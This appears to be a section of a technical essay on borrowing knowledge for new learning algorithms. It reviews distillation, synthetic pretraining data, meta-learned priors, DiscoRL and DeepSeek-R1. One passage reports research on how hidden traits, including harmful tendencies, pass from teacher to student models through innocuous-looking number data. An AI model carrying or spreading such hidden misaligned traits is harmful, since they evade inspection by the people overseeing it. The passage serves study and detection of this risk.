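The best-known evidence against Byrnes is Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022. They recorded the complete learning histories of reinforcement learning agents, from first attempts to skilled play, on many variants of a task. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from a long stretch of the preceding history. With its weights frozen, the transformer earned more reward over successive attempts at variants that were not in its training data, and in some cases it improved faster than the algorithm that had produced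 the histories.

Byrnes considers this result misleading, and the tasks partly support his view. In one, the agent has to find an unmarked goal square in a small grid. An agent would produce the same rising curve if it had a fixed habit of searching until it found a reward, then returning to that square. A transformer could pick up this habit from the recordings without acquiring a general method of learning.

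Another reader pointed to a later experiment, in which the researchers scrambled the inputs and actions of a single task so heavily that memorised solutions should not have helped. Byrnes objected that the student may reach a high score quickly just because it has watched its teacher do so. He thought a better test would be to stop the recordings while the teacher is still improving and see whether the student beats the best score in them. The reader conceded that the published curves did not settle this. Someone else tried a toy version, training a recurrent network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines. After training on sequences of 50 choices, the network kept learning until the 100th. This is weak evidence, since the strategy needs little more than a running count of how often each machine has paid out.

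Most of this dispute is irrelevant to borrowing, because a new learning algorithm would have its own rule for changing its weights and would need only knowledge from the teacher. Byrnes also separates the knowledge from the learning rule. When a reader proposed that a model could learn something in its context, write training examples about it and then train on them, he answered that the learning would come from the program that ran gradient descent. A better learning algorithm could replace that program.

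He also agreed, in an exchange with a critic, that an imitator could in principle recover a person's way of learning if it could already run a family of learning algorithms that included the person's. A capable new learner might therefore get more from watching others learn than a frozen transformer can.

A language model's outputs probably show some of its skill at learning. Its probabilities near the end of a long document depend on what it learned from the beginning, so a student that matches them has to learn the same things. But teachers mostly supply finished answers, and a student could learn many of these without getting better at working out new ones.

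### Hidden traits

A student can also pick up traits that aren't visible in the teacher's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a strong preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies picked up those tendencies too.

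The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. An exception was a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had the same starting weights. A short calculation shows why these matter. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher has since moved by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Its outputs on some input then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

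$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about, and nearly always moves somewhat towards it. Training on numbers can therefore bring along a liking for owls. If the two networks start from different weights, $J$ is different for each, and the teacher's direction has no particular meaning in the student.

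A brain-like network with its own starting weights should therefore be largely immune to this kind of transfer. A network converted from the teacher's weights and then distilled from the same teacher would not be, which is another reason to check converted models for unwanted behaviour. Even a network with its own starting weights can still learn traits that are visible in the teacher's outputs. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student inherits its teacher's biases even when its own data has none. A new kind of learner would likewise pick up a teacher's caution or honesty, but only if the teacher had occasion to show them in the training examples.

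## Synthetic curricula made by programs and by models

A short program can generate as much training material as a developer wants, without a teacher. If the program contains no information about the world, its material can only teach abstract structure, such as how to infer a rule from examples. A language model can also write down what it has learned about the world, so a developer who wants that knowledge needs access to a capable model.

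### Training on cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which one rule sets each cell's next state from the current states of the cells around it. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known example. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained transformers on such grids before showing them any text. They made the data as follows:

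1. Fill a 12-by-12 grid at random with ten symbols. Draw random weights for a small network that looks at a 3-by-3 block of cells and outputs the next state of the middle one. Each sequence gets its own network, whose weights then stay fixed.
2. Apply the rule to the whole grid again and again, and record every grid.
3. Compress the record with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, and keep it only if the result is more than half the original size. This removes sequences that freeze or fall into simple repetition.
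4. Cut each grid into 36 patches of four cells, and treat each of the 10,000 possible patches as a token. List the patches grid after grid, up to 2,048 tokens.

The transformer learns to predict the next token. A full sequence contains a little over 50 grids, with fewer than 8,000 cell updates in total, while a 3-by-3 block can take a billion different forms. The model therefore has to infer the hidden rule from the earlier grids rather than look up what happened the last time the same block appeared. Since every sequence has a new rule, the training resembles meta-learning on a very large number of small tasks.

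Lee and colleagues first trained models on 164 million of these tokens, which an ordinary processor can generate in minutes. They then discarded the embeddings and the output layer, kept the other weights, and began normal pretraining. For comparison, they first trained other models on nested brackets or on web text from two collections, C4 and FineWeb-Edu. The table shows the final perplexity of models with 1.6 billion parameters.

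| Pretraining text | No first stage | Automata | Brackets | C4 | FineWeb-Edu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web pages | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 | 14.66 |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 | 8.16 |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

Training first on automata lowered perplexity by 4 to 6% in models of 1.6 and 3 billion parameters. Counting the automata tokens, these models were 1.3 to 1.6 times faster to reach the final perplexity of models trained without the first stage. Gains on reasoning tests were mostly modest. On school mathematics problems, for example, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

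Lee and colleagues then gave the web-text models ten times as much first-stage data, 1.6 billion tokens, and let them keep their embeddings. The models trained first on automata still had 5% lower perplexity. They suggest that a model new to text spends its early training on shallow local patterns, whereas a model trained on automata has to infer rules from the start.

To find out which components stored the benefit, they reset one type at a time to random weights after the automata stage. Resetting attention hurt performance the most. Resetting the feed-forward networks and normalization layers helped on web pages and made little difference on code, so those parts had probably learned facts about automata that were useless elsewhere. The researchers also counted induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at the token that followed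 it. About a fifth of the attention heads were induction heads after automata training, compared with 1% in a random network.

The best automata also depended on the type of text. Code, which gzip shrinks to about 32% of its size, benefited most from automata whose output compresses to 30–40% of its size. Web pages compress less and benefited more from the more chaotic automata.

### How much of the gain survives

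Much of this advantage may come from weak comparison models. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of the experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found a 5.4% improvement from automata. They then changed only the standard deviation of the random embeddings at the start of pretraining, from 1 to 0.02. The model without automata improved by 9.0% and became indistinguishable from the model with them.

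Lee and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation. They tested two ways of setting the starting weights without training, and neither recovered more than a small fraction of the gain. But they did not test the size of the embeddings.

The comparison with web text also has a weakness. The web-text models were trained in two stages, and the optimizer (the part of the training program that sets the size of each step) lost its running statistics in between. Stern and colleagues found that such a reset harms a model trained on text in both stages. That may be why 1.6 billion extra tokens of good text seemed to help so little.

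Some benefit remained when text was scarce. Stern and colleagues tuned the starting weights for every method and trained a 336-million-parameter model on different amounts of text. Automata and brackets both helped at 50 and 100 million tokens, but not at a billion. The small amounts are the relevant ones for a learner with human-like sample efficiency, given Patel's figure of 200 million tokens by adulthood.

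When the researchers fixed the total computation, however, training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens worked better than using any of that computation on synthetic data. By the usual estimate of $6ND$ FLOP, the computation was enough for only about three passes through the text. Earlier research found that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, so this test compared the two methods when repetition is most useful. Data from automata might still help once further repetition does not.

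The models also forgot the automata soon after training switched to text. Making 5% of every batch synthetic data prevented this but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of text. Stern and colleagues kept their models below a billion parameters and did not look for the best number of automata tokens after changing the embeddings. Even so, their results give little reason to expect automata to save much in a large training run.

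### Getting more from the same documents

A generator can also learn to write from the student's own training data, with no stronger model involved. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, start with a model that has already trained on a fixed collection of documents. Their method has three steps:

1. Find pairs of documents in the collection with similar content, such as a research paper and a program that implements it.
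2. Train the model further to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. Give it documents from the collection, have it write a new one for each, and train a fresh model on the real and synthetic documents together.

From a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, the generator wrote one essay about espresso machines and another comparing the city's cafés with New York's. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which related documents $d_1$ and $d_2$ both express some underlying concept $c$:

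$$P(d_2 \mid d_1) = \int P(d_2 \mid c)\, P(c \mid d_1)\, dc$$

To predict the second document, the generator has to infer what the first is about and then write something else on that subject. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, so it doesn't train this ability directly.

The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters. The baseline model trained on its documents 20 times. A second model trained on the same number of tokens, but with synthetic documents in place of some of the repetition. A third trained on far more unique text.

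| | 10 billion unique tokens, 200 billion read | 50 billion unique tokens, 1 trillion read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline accuracy on six question-answering tests | 47.66% | 55.35% |
| Gain from synthetic documents (points) | 2.32 | 0.84 |
| Gain from more unique text (points) | 5.54 | 1.73 |
| Share of that gain recovered, accuracy | 42% | 48% |
| Share of that gain recovered, perplexity on web pages | 52% | 17% |
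| Synthetic documents with factual errors | 15.1% | 8.7% |

The third model had 20 times as much unique text in the smaller experiment, but nearly ten times as much in the larger one, because the deduplicated collection contained only 482 billion tokens. Yang and colleagues found in a separate test that training on 200 billion tokens twice was about as good as training on 400 billion once, so the shortage probably made little difference.

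The fall from 52% to 17% on web pages is more worrying, and makes it hard to say how well the method would scale. The comparison also counts only the tokens that the final model read, leaving out the compute used to train the first model and have it write 75 or 125 billion tokens. The method also relied on a small outside model to find the pairs. Even so, most of the gain must have come from information already in the documents that ordinary training had failed to extract.

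### Text written by stronger models

For TinyStories (2023), Eldan and Li trained very small models on simple generated stories to see how small a model could be and still write coherent English. Microsoft's phi models applied the idea to larger models, using generated text in the style of textbooks. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues report that the developers of Phi-4, a later version, credited such text with improving reasoning but acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of invented facts.

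Kang and colleagues compared generated textbooks with web pages rephrased by a model. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Neither kind of synthetic text was better than ordinary web pages when used alone, and the textbooks were clearly worse. But when there was plenty of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web pages alone. The web pages were unfiltered, which made them easy to improve on, and the speedup does not count the computation used for rephrasing.

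A textbook generated from a few keywords can contain only what the generator knows, whereas a rephrased page gets most of its content from the original. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, draws this distinction and finds that a moderately capable model is enough for rephrasing. A generator with 3 billion parameters improved a student's test scores by 3.3 points, and one with 8 billion improved them by 3.7. Kang and colleagues likewise found that a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than one with 8 billion, and was worse for one style of rewriting.

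Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found an even lower threshold in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They had models rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, question-and-answer lists, or mathematics problems. The table shows the average test scores of two students trained on equal parts mathematics problems and web text.

| Generator's parameters | 1.2-billion-parameter student | 6.2-billion-parameter student |
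| --- | --- | --- |
| 270 million | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 16.69 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 16.69 |

Repeated runs varied by up to half a point, so the differences above 1 billion parameters mean little. But a more complicated prompt, which asked the generator to plan before rewriting, worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model.

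Variety mattered more than following instructions. Niklaus and colleagues checked 1,000 mathematics problems from each of two small generators. Every one from Qwen 3 had a separate problem and solution, as instructed, while only 68% of those from SmolLM2 had a complete solution. Yet students learned more from SmolLM2, averaging 16.55 across the four formats against 14.49. The researchers blame what they call template collapse: in a larger sample of 10,000, more than three-quarters of Qwen's outputs began with the same word. (SmolLM2 had also practised rewriting during its own training, which may be another reason.)

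The loss of variety also helps explain why training still requires real text. Student models trained only on synthetic tutorials scored 12.32, while those also trained on web pages scored 14.30. Most of the difference was in everyday common sense, which the structured formats tend to leave out.

When the student needs to learn a skill from the generator, a stronger generator is more useful. In *ChartVerse* (2026), a model learned from worked examples to answer questions about charts. It did better with 100,000 examples from a teacher with 235 billion parameters than with 600,000 from a teacher with 30 billion.

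### Can a student surpass the model that wrote its text?

Synthetic text is of little use for building a better system unless a student can outperform the model that generated it. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, using a 22-billion-parameter student and a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter. Rewritten pages made up 32% of the student's training text. The student's total compute budget, including the rewriting, was about a tenth of the compute used to train the rewriter. The student predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than the rewriter did.

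That result says less about the rewrites than it seems to. An otherwise identical student that read no rewritten text also beat the rewriter on six of the 16, presumably helped by its much larger size. On average, the student with rewrites remained slightly behind, at 0.983 bits per byte against 0.972. (Bits per byte measures how much information a model would need to reconstruct the text, so lower is better.)

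The rewrites did transfer knowledge. On program code, they improved the student's score from 1.106 to 0.694, still short of the rewriter's 0.511. The rewriter had trained on a lot of code, while the student's web pages contained little.

In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues removed most of this outside knowledge. They trained a rewriter of the same size as the student on the same 5 billion tokens of web text, and used a stronger model only to rewrite 1,000 documents as examples of the format. Students got worse when they trained on the real text more than about three times. Mixing in the rewrites beat the best run on real text alone at every size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also reports that models with 3 and 8 billion parameters improved when they trained on rephrasings by models of their own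 size. A weak generator therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on how good the student can get, as long as the student also trains on real text.

### Learners that are not transformers

All the students in these experiments were transformers trained by gradient descent, so we can only infer what would happen with another kind of learner. The best clue comes from Yang and colleagues, who attribute their method's gains to a weakness of transformers, which don't readily connect what they learn from separate documents. A transformer that has read "A is B" often cannot work out "B is A" unless its training text also includes the reverse statement. Rewriting the same material in several ways makes up for this. A learner that made such connections by itself would gain much less from rewrites of text it already had.

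The automata have a similar limitation. They mainly benefit attention layers, where they help form circuits that look back through a sequence and continue its pattern. A network without attention would have to learn the same skill in some other form. An algorithm that could already infer a new rule from a few examples would gain little from training on automata, although a developer could test this with very little compute.

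Facts and explanations depend less on the learner's design, and a brain-like system might learn them from a model's text as a person does from a book. It would still need enough language and experience of the world to understand the text. Similarity between teacher and student may also matter, though the evidence is weak. In *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), which studied fine-tuning in many languages, student models did better with text from a teacher in their own model family, perhaps because the two models split text into the same tokens.

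Writing enough material would be easy, but getting the content right would be harder. Niklaus and colleagues generated about 33 million tokens per hour with SmolLM2 on one H100 GPU, so 200 million tokens would take around six hours. A transformer that reads billions of tokens can tolerate many unfinished solutions and occasional false statements because other documents correct them. A learner that picks up a fact from one or two examples could pick up an error just as quickly. The generator's quality matters surprisingly little when a transformer learns from rephrased pages, but it might therefore matter much more to a learner that needs only a small library.

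## Building a prior or a learning rule by machine search

A learner that trains on a small library depends heavily on what is built into it beforehand, and existing models could supply some of that. A developer could also use a machine search to find good starting weights or a better learning rule, much as evolution did for the brain. A few recent projects have tried this on a small scale. Their results give some idea of what such a search finds, what resources it takes, and how much a developer saves by reusing someone else's result.

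These projects all put one loop inside another. The inner loop is ordinary learning. It starts with weights $\theta$, applies a learning rule with settings $\eta$ to some data $D$, and ends with trained weights

$$\theta' = U_{\eta}(\theta, D)$$

The outer loop measures how well $\theta'$ performs, then changes either the starting weights $\theta$ or the learning rule $\eta$ to improve the next round of learning.

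### A prior from 25,000 invented languages

A Bayesian model gives every hypothesis an explicit probability before it sees any data, and then revises those probabilities. In 2022 Yang and Piantadosi published a Bayesian model that could learn many artificial languages from ten examples or fewer, but it was far too slow for real text. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to put a prior of this kind into a neural network, which can handle real text but normally needs much more data. They worked as follows:

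1. Write the prior as a program that builds languages from simple operations, such as joining, choosing and repeating. Languages that need fewer operations are more probable. In one of them, every string is an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B.
2. Use the program to generate 25,000 languages.
3. For each language, copy the network, train the copy on 10 to 200 strings, and test it on 1,000 others.
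4. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a fresh copy would do better on the test.

The last two steps are a method called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). In its simplest form, the adjustment is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_{\theta}\, L_{\text{test}}\big(U_{\eta}(\theta, D)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. The gradient passes back through the copy's entire training, so it measures how a small change at the start would affect the loss at the end.

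McCoy and Griffiths then tested the network on 56 languages it had not been trained on. It learned from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian model, whereas the same network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. It took at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took up to seven days. Ordinary pretraining on the same 25,000 languages, pooled into one collection, worked substantially worse, so the advantage came from optimizing the network for learning and not just from exposure to the languages.

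The gains were much smaller when the network was trained on real English, using 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. The invented languages had at most ten symbols and the English text had about 17,000 different words, so the researchers had to replace the network's embeddings and output layer with randomly initialized ones.

| Share of the English text | Units per layer | Perplexity, random start | Perplexity, meta-learned start |
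| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,024 | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| One half | 1,024 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| One thirty-second | 64 | 57.4 | 51.2 |

The last row shows the largest improvement at any size. Small networks gained most when they had little text, but large networks with little text gained almost nothing. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a large network needs a fair amount of English before it can adapt what it learned from strings of letters. That is discouraging for anyone who wants a large system to learn from little data. The meta-learned network was better at handling nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which fits the repeating operation in the program.

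### A preference for simplicity, or a few useful tools?

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network did not acquire a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning. MAML only changes where learning begins, and afterwards the network minimizes its prediction error with nothing to keep it close to simple languages. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the strings. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network's error rose on new strings while it kept falling on the training strings.

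They also object that the measure of success covered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In one test language, every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples the network had a perfect score, but it could tell where a string should end only in strings with up to 38 As. With 100,000 examples the limit was 45. The Bayesian model had found the exact rule, which works at any length.

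One of their results favours the network, though. After ten examples, none with more than four As, it got the ending right for up to 51 As. It must have had something like a counter before it saw the language. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz reached the same conclusion in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) by changing the languages used for meta-training. A collection that favoured complicated languages worked as well as one that favoured simple ones, so the network can't have been learning a preference for simplicity. A single language could help as much as 5,000 if it required a useful mechanism such as counting. The benefit disappeared when they replaced the network, an LSTM, with a similar type that is bad at counting.

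The search therefore seems to have found starting weights that contain a few general tools. These weights are still a prior in the broad sense of whatever a learner brings to a task, and they reduced the amount of data the learner needed. But they are not the prior that McCoy and Griffiths wrote down, so a developer who specifies one bias may get another.

### Selection without inheritance of learning

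MAML depends on a gradient through the inner loop. Evolution had no such gradient, and it could not write what an animal had learned back into the animal's genes. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, imposed both restrictions on a computer search, which they call evolutionary conditioning. Each generation has three steps:

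1. Train every network in the population briefly by gradient descent, and measure how well it then performs.
2. Choose parents from the three best.
3. Go back to the weights those parents had before training, add random noise, and use the results as the next generation.

Selection thus favours networks that are easy to train, and only starting weights pass from parent to child.

In the main experiment, networks learned which attributes belong to which items, for example that a canary can fly and sing. Performance did not improve over 4,000 generations. But when Midler and Vazquez trained the evolved networks for longer, they learned much faster than networks that had not evolved. A network from the last generation needed 148 passes through the data to exceed 99% accuracy, compared with 1,597 for an unevolved one. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving platform, the evolved networks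 performed no better than untrained ones, although they chose the same direction to push as successful networks more often than chance. Midler and Vazquez did not measure whether the evolved networks then learned this task faster.

One of the reviewers for the journal *eLife* asked how much of this was due to selection, and wanted a comparison in which networks train briefly and receive noise but do not compete. The published version has no such comparison. The settings give good reason to want one. The original weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, a standard deviation of about 0.058, and every generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If selection did nothing, the noise would accumulate over 4,000 generations to

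$$0.01 \times \sqrt{4000} \approx 0.63$$

or about eleven times the original spread. Networks of this kind learn slowly when their weights start very small, so random drift towards larger weights could explain much of the speed-up.

Drift would also explain why the evolved networks learned in an unusual order. An ordinary network first separates broad categories, such as plants and animals, and then narrower ones. The evolved networks distinguished every level from the beginning. The other reviewer suspected that evolution had merely pushed all the items apart, which makes the problem easier for gradient descent. Large random weights can do the same. Midler and Vazquez could check this by choosing parents at random, or by drawing fresh weights with the larger spread. The size of the starting weights also explained most of the benefit that Lee and colleagues had attributed to cellular automata.

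The reviewers had other doubts. The networks evolved on the same task they later learned, whereas evolution prepares an animal for many tasks. They failed after 100 passes of training but succeeded by 148, so the result may depend heavily on the settings. The method also closely resembles ES-MAML (2020), which evolves starting weights for later gradient descent. So the experiment is weak evidence that selection can build a useful prior, and we can learn little from it about how much selection adds.

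### DiscoRL, a learning rule found by machine

A reinforcement learning rule normally specifies what an agent should predict and how to correct the predictions. DQN's designers, for example, wrote the formula for updating its estimates of future reward. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a machine search for such rules using data from simple tasks, such as small grid worlds. The search produced a rule that could also train agents on Atari games.

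A larger project at Google DeepMind followed. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published it in *Nature* under the name DiscoRL. The search works like this:

1. Each agent's network outputs a policy and a set of extra numbers that have no assigned meaning.
2. A second network, the meta-network, reads the agent's actions, rewards and outputs, and produces a target for each output. The agent's weights then move so that its outputs come closer to the targets.
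3. After some of these updates, measure how much reward the agents earn, and calculate how each weight in the meta-network affected that reward through the updates. Adjust the meta-network to raise it.
4. Replace each agent with a fresh one after 20 to 200 million steps of play, so that the rule must work for beginners as well as for experienced agents.

In simplified form, the two updates are

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, \nabla_{\theta}\, d\big(f_{\theta},\, g_{\eta}\big), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\, \nabla_{\eta}\, J(\theta')$$

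where $f_{\theta}$ stands for the agent's outputs, $g_{\eta}$ for the targets, $d$ for the distance between them, and $J$ for the reward. The targets count as fixed while the agent updates. When the search ends, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and it can train new agents that start from random weights.

A search using 57 Atari games produced the first rule, Disco57. Oh and colleagues tested it on two collections not used in the search: ProcGen, whose levels are generated by a program, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both collections to the search, which produced Disco103, and tested the two rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing algorithms, and that it improved as the search used more varied games. It also worked for agents with far more parameters than those in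 the search. The extra numbers had come to help predict events such as large rewards.

Other researchers have since had mixed results with the released Disco103 rule. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) compared it with DQN on six tasks, using small networks and 4 million steps per agent. He also ran his own search with DiscoRL's method, but replaced the human-designed games with 16 generated ones, each run by a network with random weights. The table gives average scores for five agents, and higher is better.

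| Task | Rule before Gaspard's search | Rule after it | Disco103 | DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six games. Breakout and Space Invaders were among the games used to find the rule, so unfamiliar games can't fully explain the losses. Gaspard's agents were also much smaller than DiscoRL's, read the game's memory instead of its screen image, and played for far fewer than the 200 million steps used in DiscoRL's own Atari tests. A rule can evidently work well under the conditions in which it was found and worse under others. Gaspard's own rule lost to DQN on all six games, though it had clearly learned something from games that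 no human designed.

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tests Disco103 on tasks in which agents must cooperate, which were not included in the search that produced it. In one navigation task, Disco103 was behind a standard hand-designed method after 131,000 steps but ahead after a million. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained by the standard method scored 18.5 with their usual partners and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained by Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

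Of these searches, DiscoRL comes closest to finding a new learning algorithm by machine. Its search determined only the targets, though, and agents still learn by gradient descent in networks that people designed.

### What the searches cost

In every case, the search used far more experience than a single use of its result requires. The units in the table differ from row to row, so the ratios can't be used to rank the methods.

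| Search | Used in the search | One later use | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McCoy and Griffiths | About 28 million strings | 100 strings | 280,000 |
| Midler and Vazquez | About 40 million training passes | 148 passes | 270,000 |
| Disco57 | About 34 billion steps of play | 200 million steps | 170 |
| Gaspard | 225 million steps of play | 4 million steps | 56 |

(The first figure counts training and test strings for 25,000 languages. The second assumes 100 networks in each of 4,000 generations, with 100 passes each.)

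A search saves more than it uses only if people use the result often enough. Midler and Vazquez's starting weights save about 1,450 passes each time, so it would take roughly 28,000 uses to make up for the search. McCoy and Griffiths's network might learn a language from 100 strings where an ordinary one needs 1,000. At that rate, it would have to learn about 31,000 languages to save as many strings as the search used, although a program can generate such strings with very little computation. If Disco57 let an agent use 200 million steps instead of 400 million, training about 170 agents would save as many steps as the search used.

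People can reuse a learning rule without repeating the search that found it. The search for Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPUv3 cores. Google DeepMind released the rule under a licence that lets anyone use it, so Gaspard, and Luo and Li, could use it.

The search for Disco103 used little compute by the standards of large language models. Google rates a TPUv3 chip, which has two cores, at 123 trillion operations per second, so the search can't have used more than about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Pretraining Qwen2.5-7B on 18 trillion tokens took about $7.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the usual estimate, at least 28 times as much. If a search for a brain-like algorithm took no more compute than the Disco103 search, filling the new system with knowledge would take more compute than finding its learning rule, so borrowing knowledge would save more than borrowing the rule.

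But a search for a brain-like algorithm might take much more compute. DiscoRL partly gets around Byrnes's objection that each trial of a learning algorithm takes too long, because every round of learning shows which way to change the current rule, whereas a plain trial would return only a score. But its agents ran for at most 200 million steps. An algorithm whose advantage appears only after the equivalent of a childhood would need much longer inner loops, so each round of the search would take correspondingly more compute.

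The results also differ in how easily others can reuse them. The DiscoRL rule takes only actions, rewards and an agent's outputs as input, so it can train networks of many designs. Meta-learned starting weights fit only one architecture, and McCoy and Griffiths found that their method worked less well on transformers than on LSTMs, even when they repeated the whole search. The program that generates their languages is much easier to reuse. It fits in a 21-kilobyte file, and a developer could use it to meta-train any learner that supports meta-training.

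### Do language models contain a prior, or mainly content?

McCoy and Griffiths distinguish their method from ordinary pretraining on similar grounds. Pretraining gives a model information that is useful for later tasks, and any improvement in how it learns is a by-product, whereas their method optimizes learning directly. They also point out that pretraining datasets are about a million times larger than their 21-kilobyte program. A language model has clearly absorbed a lot of content, but it is harder to tell whether it has also become a better learner, because a model needs fewer examples if it already knows a lot about a subject or if it learns new subjects quickly.

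The answer may depend on how the model is learning. Pretraining must have given language models a fairly good prior for learning in context, since they can often pick up a new notation from the prompt. When they learn by changing their weights, they seem to need far more examples, if Patel is right.

Training can also improve in-context learning. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained models specifically to use a new word after seeing it in a few sentences. A model trained from scratch on about as much language as a child hears did this about as well as a large language model pretrained on orders of magnitude more text. The same training also improved models that were already pretrained. So for this one skill, most of the pretraining text was unnecessary, and pretraining alone had not produced the best prior.

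Better evidence would come from tasks where knowledge of the pretraining content can't help. Researchers could invent languages with random symbols and count how many examples a pretrained model needs to learn them, compared with a model of the same design that starts from random weights. The tests should include strings much longer than the examples, since Well and colleagues showed that tests on short, common strings can easily mislead. Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining on English can replace a large amount of Python training data, but that benefit may come from the many English words in Python programs.

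A second test could keep the structure of real text but consistently replace each word with its own meaningless symbol. Facts tied to particular words would then be useless, while general tools for finding and continuing patterns should still work. These tools include Goodale and colleagues' counters and the attention circuits that Lee and colleagues' models kept from the automata. Language models probably have many such tools, along with a much larger amount of content.

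The comparison most relevant to bootstrapping would use the new learning algorithm itself. MAML finds initial weights from which a few steps of gradient descent produce good performance, and those weights might be a poor start for any other learning rule. If the tools in a language model are equally specific to gradient descent, a brain-like system could take the model's content, perhaps as text, but would have to get its prior from its own design or from another search.

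## DeepSeek-R1 and access to the knowledge in frontier models

To borrow knowledge from an existing model in any form, a new system's developers need access to a model that has it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. It is the best-documented case of a new training method spreading between companies, and of the resulting skill being transferred to smaller models with little computation. The release also started a dispute over who may learn from whose models.

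### Practice on checkable answers

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when stuck. It solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, while the older GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI did not publish the details of the training. It also showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

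About four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a method that worked about as well. DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It first made a version called R1-Zero, which practised without any worked examples:

1. Give the model a question whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a definite result or a programming task with tests.
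2. Have the model write 16 attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
3. Reward an attempt for a correct answer and for following the required layout. The content of the reasoning earns nothing by itself.
4. Compare each attempt with the others in its group, and make the better ones more likely.

The comparison in the last step uses the formula

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

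where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. Suppose four attempts are correct and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all sixteen fail, there is no difference between them to learn from.

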